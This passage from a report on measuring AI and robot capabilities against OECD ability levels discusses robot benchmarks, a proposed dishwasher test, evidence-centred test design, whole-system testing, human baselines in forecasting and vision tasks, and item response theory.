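The simplest remedy is to standardise the objects. Laboratories buy the same household items or build the same fixture from instructions, then publish their success rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, designed task boards for assembly, on which a robot inserts pegs, meshes gears, plugs in connectors and tightens screws. A board is cheap and makes small differences in precision easy to measure. But the robots and cameras still differ between laboratories, and engineers can tune a robot to one board. A bare board also lacks the clutter that the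 OECD requires for assembly at level 4.

The METRICS project (Metrological Evaluation and Testing of Robots in International Competitions) applied the methods of a measurement laboratory to robot competitions. LNE, France's national metrology laboratory, led the project with EU funding from 2020. It ran contests in health care, inspection and maintenance, agriculture, and flexible manufacturing. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) includes a chapter on LNE's methods, with weeding robots from METRICS and an earlier project, ROSE, as an example.

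An ordinary weeding contest could give the prize to the robot that removes the most weeds. To measure how well a robot weeds, experts must first record which plants are weeds, and testers must then score recognition and removal separately. A robot that clears 60% of the weeds may have recognised only 60% of them, or it may have recognised them all and missed 40% with its tool. Testers must also record conditions such as soil and light so that someone can repeat the test next season. This makes METRICS a good model for a programme that assigns capability levels, because a ranking alone would not show whether the winner performed well.

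### Simulated homes

Simulation removes most of the practical obstacles. Every entrant gets the same robot and rooms, and a computer can reset a kitchen in seconds. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and Wong, 2024) defined 1,000 everyday activities, using a survey of what people wanted robots to do for them. The yearly BEHAVIOR Challenge uses some of these activities, with a prize pool of $11,000 in 2026. Its simulated robot has two arms, a wheeled base and three cameras, and has to complete jobs such as cooking or tidying across several rooms.

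The contest reports a success rate, which counts only fully completed tasks, and a Q-score, which gives partial credit for each goal condition met. If a robot puts three of four cups in the sink, it gets a Q-score of 0.75, but the attempt does not count as a success. The 2025 results below come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and the 2026 results come from He and colleagues, whose entry came second.

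| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Private trials per task | 10 | 20 |
| Time limit, as a multiple of average human time | 2 | 1.5 |
| Winner's success rate | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Winner's Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |

Most of the improvement seems real, although the two winners faced different tests. On the 50 tasks shared by both contests, He and colleagues report a success rate of 38.1% for their own system on the public starting arrangements. The 2025 winner achieved 11.2% with a longer time limit.

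These scores are still poor evidence for level 4, which requires a robot to adapt to changing conditions. Entrants receive 200 human demonstrations of every task, and the final test uses the same tasks in new arrangements. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), the winning team's report on its 2025 entry, says that the contest requires "very limited generalization". The team replaced written instructions with a learned code for each of the 50 tasks, so its system could not be given any other task.

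Reliability is another weakness. When He and colleagues counted only the best result for each starting arrangement across all their earlier evaluations, the success rate rose from about 41% to 79.5%. Some version of the system had therefore succeeded at least once on most of the arrangements. But an OECD level requires consistent performance, and a household needs the robot to succeed the first time.

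Simulation can also favour slow systems. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 14 tasks that their policy (the program that turns camera images into movements) did badly. Astra wrote short programs to move the robot and reached an average Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. The team chose the 14 tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the gap would probably be smaller on other tasks. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, because the simulation paused while Astra computed its next action, whereas food in a real kitchen would have kept cooking.

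Private starting arrangements are worth the effort. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS completed 45.4% of trials on the public arrangements. The official entry under that name completed 32.0% on the private ones. The two versions may differ, but tuning to the public arrangements could also explain part of the gap. He and colleagues' system had almost identical results on the public and private arrangements.

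The greatest advantage of simulation is that it allows many more trials than physical robots do. At RoboEval, another simulated contest in 2026, the three leading entries were too close to separate on 50 starting arrangements per task. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports that the organisers then ran each entry on 1,000 unpublished arrangements per task. Hardly any laboratory could run that many trials on a physical robot. The success rates were 99.3%, 99.1% and 98.9%, so the test is nearly saturated.

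### Shared robots that anyone can use remotely

Testing at a shared facility still uses a physical robot but removes the differences between laboratories. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, such as inserting a charger or hanging up mugs. For the real tasks, entrants run their policy on their own computer and connect it over the internet to a standard robot station with fixed cameras and lights.

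Before each trial, a staff member lays a transparent picture of the correct starting layout over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 180 in total. Three people score the recordings without knowing which policy produced them, and entrants can appeal.

In July 2026 the best of ten policies, π0.5, completed 12.8% of the real trials. Expert human operators controlling the same kinds of robot completed 100%, so the hardware could do every task. Without this comparison, a tester could not tell whether the software or the gripper was at fault. π0.5 scored 21.7% on one of the facility's three robot types and 3.3% on another, but each type has its own six tasks, so the difference may come from the tasks as much as the robots.

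The simulated half of RoboDojo scores five abilities separately. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took first place in September 2026, and *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) notes that it did so without any robot training. DM0.5, the best policy built for robots, came second.

| Simulated tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Expert human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes and objects | 30.5% | 11.0% | 87.8% |
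| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| New instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 79.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 76.0% |

Astra and DM0.5 have similar averages, but Astra handles new instructions far better, while DM0.5 is better at precise movement. Level 4 requires both skills, so the separate scores matter more than the average.

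RoboDojo also comes close to testing level 4 vision. For some tasks, Chen and colleagues ran half the trials in standard scenes and half with different backgrounds, lighting and objects, and up to 25 pieces of clutter. The policy that did best in the standard scenes scored 22.0 out of 100 there and 1.6 in the changed scenes. The robot may have failed to recognise the object, or recognised it but reached badly. To test vision alone, testers could show the system the same scenes and ask it only to mark the object and a good place to grip it.

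### Trials in many laboratories

RoboArena, by Atreya and colleagues, compared robot policies in pairs, and only the two runs in a pair had to start from the same conditions. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks. A central server assigned each evaluator two policies without naming them. The evaluator ran one, restored the scene and ran the other, then gave each a progress score and said which did better.

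The study included seven policies and 612 such comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from paired comparisons matched the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favoured RoboArena, because the full results came from its own scenes and tasks, but it is still good evidence that variety matters more than strict standardisation for ranking general-purpose policies.

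A ranking alone can't establish a capability level, and neither can the progress scores. Evaluators can choose harder tasks as robots improve. Atreya and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means that an average progress score of 60 in one year may represent more ability than a 60 the year before. A testing programme could fix this by reserving part of each evaluator's time for a fixed set of tasks.

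### How well simulation predicts real results

*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The team built 16 household tasks twice, once with real objects and once in a simulation that matched the objects' appearance and physical behaviour. GPT-6 Astra tried each task three times in each setting.

| Type of task | Example | Real successes | Simulated successes |
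|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a grip and aligning objects | Hanging up a hat | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Controlling force with a steady grip | Pulling out a drawer | 10 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Controlling force while changing grip | Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Ten of the 16 tasks had the same number of successes in both settings, and the other six differed by one. This is encouraging, but the results could come from either an excellent simulation or a mediocre one. Four of the ten matches are tasks on which Astra always failed, and a poor simulation could have produced those zeros too. Each task also had only three trials per setting, which is very few. A system that succeeds half the time would get the same count in two sets of three trials only 31% of the time, even if both sets were run in the real world.

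RoboDojo allows a rougher check with more systems, since it has both simulated and real scores for ten policies. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The best policy and the two worst were the same in both settings, but simulation did not predict the order of the seven in between. InternVLA-A1, for example, came eighth in simulation and second on real robots. Chen and colleagues did not design the real tasks as copies of the simulated ones, and they trained the policies separately for each setting. The comparison therefore shows the risk of generalising from a simulated benchmark to different physical tasks, as leaderboard readers usually do.

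Simulated scores can also be lower than real ones. RoboDojo's human operators succeeded in 76% of simulated trials and 100% of real ones. The tasks differed, but controlling a robot through a headset may account for part of the difficulty in simulation. Raw percentages from different physical tests are also hard to compare. π0.5 completed 12.8% of RoboDojo's real trials but 26.7% of those in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, which used 12 other tabletop tasks.

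Simulation is therefore good enough to rule out very weak systems and to find which conditions cause failures. It can't yet establish that a robot has reached a given level of ability, at least for tasks that depend on touch and force. A programme should run several systems on matched real and simulated versions of each type of task, with far more than three trials each, to measure how much the results differ.

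### Staged contests

A staged contest uses simulation to decide who gets time on real robots. The 2023 HomeRobot contest, in which robots had to fetch objects in a home, began with a simulated phase and ended with a physical one. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) reports that 61 teams made 368 submissions to the first phase, which would have been too many to run on real robots. The best success rate was 10.8%, and the runner-up reached 3.2%.

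The first stage could remove the wrong teams. If organisers had admitted only the five of RoboDojo's ten policies with the highest simulated scores, they would have excluded InternVLA-A1. It is safer to set a low threshold in simulation and add a few places in the physical stage by lottery. The lottery entrants' results would also show how many good systems the threshold excludes.

RoboCup@Home is a yearly contest for service robots, with several physical stages held in a mock home. Robots have to understand spoken requests, move around people and fetch objects, so the contest covers more of the robotic intelligence scale than a tabletop benchmark does. The organisers revise the tasks regularly, which discourages teams from preparing for one fixed routine but makes progress from year to year hard to measure.

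### An invented dishwasher test

The OECD gives unloading a dishwasher as a typical level 4 manipulation task. To turn this into a test, a programme could build three kitchens with different dishwashers, cupboards and lighting, and collect 150 objects that entrants have never seen, including wet glasses, heavy pans, flexible plastic lids and hinged utensils.

Each load has 22 items, at least half of them partly hidden behind others. Twenty are clean and belong in cupboards or drawers that already contain other things. The other two are still dirty, and the robot should leave them in the machine. The robot gets photographs showing where each type of item goes, and it may ask one question per load, because the OECD allows for human confirmation at level 4.

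The time limit is based on how long people take. If ten volunteers take a median of five minutes per load, the robot gets ten minutes, because level 4 requires work under time pressure but not at human speed. The clock keeps running while the robot computes its next action. Entrants bring their own robots because an OECD level describes the best complete system of any type, although differences in hardware would prevent a fair comparison of software.

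A load counts as a success only if all 22 items end up in the right place within ten minutes and nothing breaks. To pass, a robot must succeed with at least 48 of 60 loads, including at least 14 of the 20 in each kitchen, so that it can't pass by doing well in only two kitchens. If a robot handles each item correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 0.99²², or about 80%, of loads, which is the overall share needed to pass. At 95% per item, it completes only 32%. The programme should also publish the success rate per item, because it would show progress long before any robot passes.

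Ten of the 60 loads begin with something wrong, such as a glass lying under the rack. Recovery has to be tested deliberately because failures otherwise occur at random and too rarely to measure. In one coffee-making trial in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a robot recovered from a badly placed filter in 14 of 100 attempts. With an added module that took its recent movements into account, it recovered in 94.

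The 60 loads take at most ten hours of robot time, and resetting the kitchen takes about as long, so one team could test a robot in three working days. A matched simulation could run thousands of practice loads beforehand, and comparing its predictions with the 60 real results would show how far to trust the simulation in later tests.

A pass would not be enough to establish level 4 for manipulation as a whole, because that level also includes assembly in clutter and work that depends on force, such as scrubbing a surface, and each of those needs its own test. For robotic intelligence, the programme could reuse the kitchens and tell the robot only to get the room ready for breakfast. The usual cupboard might be full, and someone might walk in halfway through and take a mug.

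## Turning a level description into a test

The dishwasher test was fairly easy to write because the OECD's description names a job whose result anyone can see. Most descriptions of the upper levels are more abstract. Level 4 on the metacognition scale, for example, includes "active regulation of thought processes", which testers can't observe. Test designers in education often face this problem, and one of their standard methods is evidence-centred design. They first decide what they want to claim about the test-taker, then what behaviour would support the claim, and then which tasks would bring out that behaviour. As *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) explains, designers make these decisions before they write any questions. *ECBD* (2024) adapts the method to benchmarks for AI that processes language.

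### How well researchers specify their benchmarks

Many benchmark makers work less carefully. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords and an AI model to narrow them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the final 445 and recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject.

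| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Treats it as a combination of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Reuses material from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Consists of complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The figure for construct validity is generous because it counts developers who only argued that their design came closer to what users want.

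When a second expert checked 46 of the review's papers, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52). But disagreement among reviewers is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16% for basic statistics. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and everything from 2025 and 2026.

### From claims to task families

The first step is to split a level description into claims that a system could meet or fail separately. At level 4 on the vision scale, a system copes with large changes in lighting, tells similar objects apart and improves through feedback. A factory camera might do the first two without ever learning from feedback, so improving through feedback is a separate claim.

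Designers then write down what results they would expect if each claim were true and if it were false. For example, evidence that a system improves through feedback would be fewer errors on new pictures after a round of corrections. If no possible result would count against a claim, they should rewrite or drop it.

The next step is to build task families, which are sets of tasks made from one template. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that test designers call features that change a task's difficulty "radicals" and features that should make no difference "incidentals". In a test of object recognition, the dimness of the light is a radical and the colour of the tablecloth should be an incidental. Tasks that differ only in incidentals should be equally hard, so a programme can swap one for another.

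The answer format should also be incidental to the test, but often it isn't. In 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, some answers had to follow a structured format such as JSON, so a model can fail through formatting errors alone. Designers can vary the format, as Burnell and colleagues also recommend, or let a system try again after a formatting error.

Finally, each family needs control tasks, which are as similar as possible to the real ones but don't require the ability being tested. A system that fails the controls has some other problem.

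### Examples that do not match their levels

The OECD's metacognition scale looks like a good starting point for a test because, unlike the other scales, it describes tasks rather than systems. Each level also has an example.

| Level | What the description requires | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic interpretation of familiar material, with most details given | A robot must cook vichyssoise (a cold soup) for lactose-intolerant guests and say how long it will take |
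| 2 | Checking its own understanding; partly familiar material | An assistant does the weekly shopping on a budget and asks the customer only when in doubt |
| 3 | Combining familiar and unfamiliar ideas; judging its own knowledge | A robot meets a kind of door handle it has never seen |
| 4 | Ambiguous problems in unfamiliar fields, with incomplete information | An assistant checks whether some paperwork has all its attachments |
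| 5 | Long-term tasks; trade-offs between goals, resources and skills; delegating, improving itself or giving up | An assistant finds a file named after an eclipse and emails it |

The level 5 example is a short task on one computer, not a long-term one. The assistant may have to give up, but it doesn't have to delegate anything or improve itself. The soup example, at level 1, seems more demanding, because the robot has to judge whether it can adapt the recipe, get the ingredients and do all the cooking with the tools in the kitchen. The description includes such judgements about resources and skills only at level 5.

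The examples also differ in ways unrelated to metacognition. A language model with access to a computer could attempt the tasks at levels 4 and 5 but not those at levels 1 and 3, which need a body. A robot that fails to open the door may have understood how the handle works but had too weak a grip.

*Metacognition and critical thinking* (Jiang Chen, 2024), a bachelor's thesis by a co-author of the OECD scale, is part of the research behind that scale. It used GPT-4 to rate 180 benchmark questions for how much metacognition they demand. None reached level 5, so the data couldn't show what a task at that level looks like. The thesis estimates how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do at level 5 by extending a straight line from their results at the four lower levels.

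### A better specification for level 4

The OECD's description of level 4 mixes conditions with abilities. The unfamiliar field, ambiguous problem and incomplete information are conditions that should hold in every task. That leaves three claims about what the system can do, which correspond to the scale's three dimensions.

Testers could invent a field so that it is unfamiliar to every system. For example, the assistant could work for a fictional country's museum service, which lends objects under its own rules.

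| Claim | Task family | Evidence | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| It notices when its method has stopped working and changes it | Match 40 objects to catalogue entries by number; halfway through, the catalogue is renumbered without notice | Few wrong matches before it finds another method | A notice announces the new numbers |
| It knows how far to trust its own judgement | Decide which loans the rules allow, and state a probability for each decision | Higher confidence in right decisions than in wrong ones | The rule that settles the case appears next to it |
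| It works out what information is missing | Prepare loan files, some of which lack a required document | It asks the right office for the right document, and only when necessary | A checklist names the missing document |

In the first family, the main radical is how plausible the wrong entries look. The mistake is obvious if the old number for a vase now leads to an anchor, but the assistant has to check the details if it leads to another vase from the same century. The names of the museums and the order of the objects are incidentals. Some runs should keep the old numbers throughout, to catch an assistant that changes its method for no reason.

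The controls show why an assistant fails. Suppose two assistants each prepare 60% of the incomplete loan files correctly. With the checklist, one gets 95% right and the other 62%. The first can do the work but often fails to notice what is missing. The second has trouble with the work itself, so its 60% score is weak evidence about its metacognition.

Such closely matched controls are better than a set of unrelated questions. Jiang Chen used 867 general questions for contrast, many of them from academic exams, on the assumption that they need little metacognition, but GPT-4 rated many of the exam questions at level 4. The thesis then used AUC to measure how well the ratings predicted which questions a model would answer correctly. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-3.5, the metacognition ratings had an AUC of 0.716 on the metacognition questions and 0.603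 on the contrast questions, as expected. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.688 and 0.651, a gap so small that the ratings may have measured difficulty in general.

### Piloting and revising

A pilot with a few people and several AI systems should come before any official result. People are especially useful for finding bad answer keys. One of the 180 questions gives a sentence about a film in which Jasmine mistrusts Aladdin, and asks whether she mistrusts another character, Iago. The key is "Neither", meaning the text doesn't settle it. Jiang Chen thinks the answer should be "False" and presents the question as an example of high demand. The key is defensible, but if careful readers disagree about the answer, the question needs rewriting.

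The pilot should also show whether the incidentals make no difference, which takes many tasks. If a system gets about 60% right on each of two versions of a task family, with 50 tasks per version, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 19 percentage points, so a ten-point gap would not show whether the incidentals matter.

Bean and colleagues also recommend an error analysis. In the museum test, someone would read the failed attempts and sort them by cause. If most of the assistants that missed the renumbering had noticed something odd but had no way to search the catalogue by description, the test was measuring the poor search tool it gave them. The designers would then fix the tool and run a second pilot with new tasks.

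### One level or a profile

Even with a good test of each claim, combining the results is still a problem. An OECD level covers several dimensions, and a system can be strong on some and weak on others. The two invented systems below have different weaknesses.

| System | Changing a failing method | Judging its own confidence | Finding what is missing | Level if it needs all three | Level if most are enough |
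|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

System A might follow a useless method for hours, while system B would start work with half the documents missing. An employer would want to know which one it was buying, but the two have the same level under either OECD rule.

Real systems have had similarly uneven results. On problem solving, the OECD's experts put language models at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language but at level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve. The OECD's scales also place hallucination at different levels, so a system that stopped inventing facts would meet a level 3 requirement on one scale and level 5 requirements on two others.

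Jiang Chen's thesis contains some direct evidence for profiles. It merged three dimensions into one five-level scale to simplify the assessment, then compared the two versions. The three separate ratings predicted the success of a family of Google models with an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.635 for the merged rating. Part of the advantage may come from finer measurement, because the separate ratings ran from 1 to 10 instead of having five levels.

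Later work has kept the dimensions apart. *Scales++* (2025) describes a set of 18 scales on which GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5, with critical thinking, calibration and identifying relevant information as three of them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses such ratings to work out a system's ability on each scale. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

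chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (demand − ability)))

where k sets how steeply success falls as the demand rises. The ability is the demand at which the system succeeds half the time, provided the task's other demands are lower. One model in the paper has an ability of 4.3 on one scale. That may sound like a pass at level 4, but the OECD requires reliable performance. If k were 1.5, this model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks with a demand of about 2.8 or less.

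There is also a case against profiles. GPT-4's ratings on Jiang Chen's three dimensions were strongly correlated (0.77 to 0.88), so the dimensions may be hard to separate in practice. Seven people who rated 20 of the questions agreed moderately on two of the dimensions but poorly on calibration (average correlation between raters of 0.27). Researchers can also easily propose more dimensions than anyone has shown to exist. In *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)*, Doleh and Chinnam (2026) describe nine dimensions for text-based AI but have not yet tested them on any system.

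The usual check is whether scores on tests of the same dimension correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other dimensions. This combines what psychologists call convergent and discriminant validity, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts to 56 AI benchmarks. A programme should publish a dimension separately only if the dimension passes this check.

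The OECD chose a single level because it is easier for the public to understand. A programme could keep that advantage by publishing the highest level a system reaches on all dimensions and naming the dimension that limits it. Systems A and B would both be reported at level 2, with a different limiting dimension named for each.

### Whether human abilities suit machines

Splitting a level into dimensions doesn't help if the dimensions are wrong for machines. Scales drawn from human abilities rely on the assumption that skills which go together in people also go together in AI. If they don't, a test that is valid for people can be a poor test of AI. Bean and colleagues give an example from AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A person who solves these problems could solve the same ones with larger numbers, given a calculator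 or more time. Language models have had trouble with larger numbers, so their AIME scores don't predict how well they would do on those versions.

Some machine abilities also can't be measured on a human scale. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework comes from human psychology, mention perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They think some aspects of human cognition probably don't apply to AI.

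The OECD replies that human abilities are "relatively fixed over time". This is a good answer to the worry that the scales will go out of date, but it doesn't answer the objection about fit, because a stable scale can still group the wrong things together. The OECD also concedes that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the reference point is less fixed than it suggests.

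The better reason to base the level descriptions on human abilities is the purpose of the scales. Employers designed most jobs for people, so a government that wants to know which jobs AI could do needs a description in human terms. An engineer who wants to know why a system fails may need different categories. Using human abilities is reasonable as long as the tests don't assume that a machine that passes one task can do similar ones. Each claim therefore needs to be tested with more task families than a human exam would need.

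Describing what tasks demand, as the metacognition scale does, may not avoid the dispute. The OECD says the scale was written without reference to AI or humans. However, the instructions for Jiang Chen's three separate ratings were to judge how hard each question would be for "an average respondent", and it is hard to imagine such a respondent who isn't human.

### Testing a model or a whole system

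A specification also has to state whether the test covers the language model alone or the whole product. The model alone can only produce text, while the product may also search the web, run programs and keep notes. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how the parts work together, and results for the model alone would not show how the product performs in use.

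They also acknowledge two drawbacks. First, the same model seems more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results with two different harnesses show how large this effect can be. Second, a tool can replace the ability under test. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers.

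Sometimes a better task design makes the tool unnecessary. GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, is meant to test reasoning, but a model that reasons correctly can still get the answer wrong through an arithmetic mistake. Its developers therefore gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest accepting an unfinished expression such as 17 × 24 as the answer and having the scoring program calculate the result. Every model would then face the same test, whether or not it had a calculator.

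A test for an OECD level should cover the whole system, because the levels describe the best AI of any type. In the museum test, any tool that entrants bring should count as part of their system. They can't prepare a program for the museum's rules, since they don't see the rules until the test begins. Testers need to be more careful about the tools they supply. They can provide email and a searchable rulebook, but not a program that lists the missing documents, because that would do the assistant's job for it.

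Where developers allow it, testers should run the model a second time with a simple harness that is the same for every entrant. If a system reaches level 4 only with its own software, the result still counts, but a company that buys access to the model alone shouldn't expect the same performance.

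## Human baselines and the step from scores to a level

If an assistant decides 72% of the museum's loans correctly, the score alone doesn't show which capability level the assistant has reached. People might score 95% on the same loans, or only 60%. A programme therefore needs a human baseline, the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. It also needs a rule for turning scores into levels.

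### DeepMind's protocol

In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage procedure. Testers first run the AI system on a broad set of tasks for each of the framework's ten faculties. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and finally calculate the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues also set five requirements for the tasks.

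| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Each task targets a specific ability | Testers can tell which weakness caused a failure |
| The questions stay private | A system may otherwise repeat answers it has seen |
| An independent body audits the tasks and the results | Other researchers can have confidence in the findings |
| The tasks range from easy to extremely hard for people | AI finds some tasks hard that people find easy |
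| The tasks vary in structure and format | Quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores |

People and AI systems should get the same instructions, answer format and tools. The human sample should be demographically representative of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues exclude other adults because many real-world tasks draw on knowledge people acquire through formal education.

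This is a sensible baseline for general abilities, but it doesn't suit every OECD level. One of the OECD's examples for level 5 on the knowledge scale is arguing legal cases, and a representative sample would contain very few lawyers. The protocol is also still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems.

### Conditions that change the human score

Many benchmarks have no usable human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

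To see how much such details matter, the team tested people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. When people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people under the first condition but only six did under the second, so for seven models the result depended on how the team tested people.

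Kang and colleagues recommend the slower condition as the standard because it is closer to the way testers run AI models. The answer format also needs to be the same for humans and models. The team had cut every question to two options. When it restored the original two to five options on a subset, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points.

Even when people and an AI get the same questions, the people may be unable to see details that the AI can. V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%, but the team's participants reached at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions. They couldn't zoom in, and some details were probably too small to make out on the screen. Testers should let people zoom, or say that the display limited the human score.

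### Average people, professionals and top experts

In forecasting, whether AI is above human level depends on which people a programme chooses as its baseline. ForecastBench asks AI systems and people to estimate the probability of future events and compares their Brier scores, where lower is better. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.081. The median forecast from the general public had dropped from second to 22nd place on the leaderboard in a year. AI was therefore already more accurate than the public but still less accurate than the best forecasters.

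The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later concluded that AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters too. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects to this, citing another ForecastBench leaderboard on which superforecasters rank first overall and lead the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions (higher is better). Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company and has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. The institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

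Results from another forecasting site, Metaculus, also depend on the comparison group. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, standard AI models were approaching the site's combined crowd forecast in May 2026 but remained far below its professional forecasters. Those results exclude systems built specifically for forecasting, so they understate what AI could do.

| Baseline | Question it can answer | Main drawback |
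|---|---|---|
| Representative adults | Can AI do what most people can? | Most people can't do specialist work at all |
| Trained professionals | Can AI do this kind of job? | The result depends on their speciality and experience |
| Top experts | Has AI reached the limit of human ability? | Few people qualify, so the measurement is imprecise |

Professionals are the best default baseline for levels that describe work, and representative adults for levels that describe everyday abilities. A programme should choose the group when it writes the test, because if it waits for the results, it can pick the group that leads to the verdict it prefers.

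Top experts are expensive to test. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI designs research experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of their topics. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before starting. They had the same time limit and computing budget as the AI, and the same AI model to write their code. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt counted as the baseline.

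Counting only the best expert attempt makes the baseline stricter as the number of experts grows. If an AI system is exactly as good as the experts and everyone's results vary randomly, it has a one-in-three chance of beating both experts when there are two, and a one-in-five chance of beating all of them when there are four. An AI system that equals a typical expert would therefore usually look worse. *TasteVal*'s rule suits a test of whether AI exceeds the best available people, but a test of professional competence should use the median attempt.

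Small groups also give imprecise averages. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 20 people has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the average of 200 people about 2. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. It also recommends calculating the necessary sample size beforehand. Tests in other fields could follow the same advice.

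### Percentiles among people

The simplest way to interpret a score is to report the percentage of people the system outperforms, as DeepMind's protocol does. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. One at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample on each.

Measuring high percentiles of human performance requires large samples. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the top 1% of the population, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A sample of about 300 people reduces that chance to 5%.

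Burnell and colleagues treat a system that is above the median on all ten faculties as a match for at least half the sample. This seems to understate the system's performance. If the ten scores were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. Real abilities are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but such a person would still be unusual. The ten percentiles are therefore more informative than the summary.

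The OECD's levels describe what a system can do, so assigning one requires comparing the system's performance with the level's description as well as finding its percentile among people's scores. Suppose only 30% of people can find the missing document in a complicated loan file. A system that finds it half the time is better than most people but still too unreliable to meet the description of level 4.

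### Item response theory

Item response theory, which the OECD uses in its PISA tests, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A common version of the formula is

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, a test-taker of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3.

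Statistical software estimates θ and b by finding the values that best explain who answered which questions correctly. Two groups can then receive comparable scores from different tests, as long as the tests share some questions. Burnell and colleagues suggest this method as a more robust alternative to adding up the scores for each faculty.

Its weakness for AI is that a question's difficulty depends on who has answered it. This works well for people because the human population changes slowly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* argues that the population of AI models changes so fast that adding a few new models can alter the results for the old ones. A programme could estimate difficulty from human answers instead, but some questions that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa.

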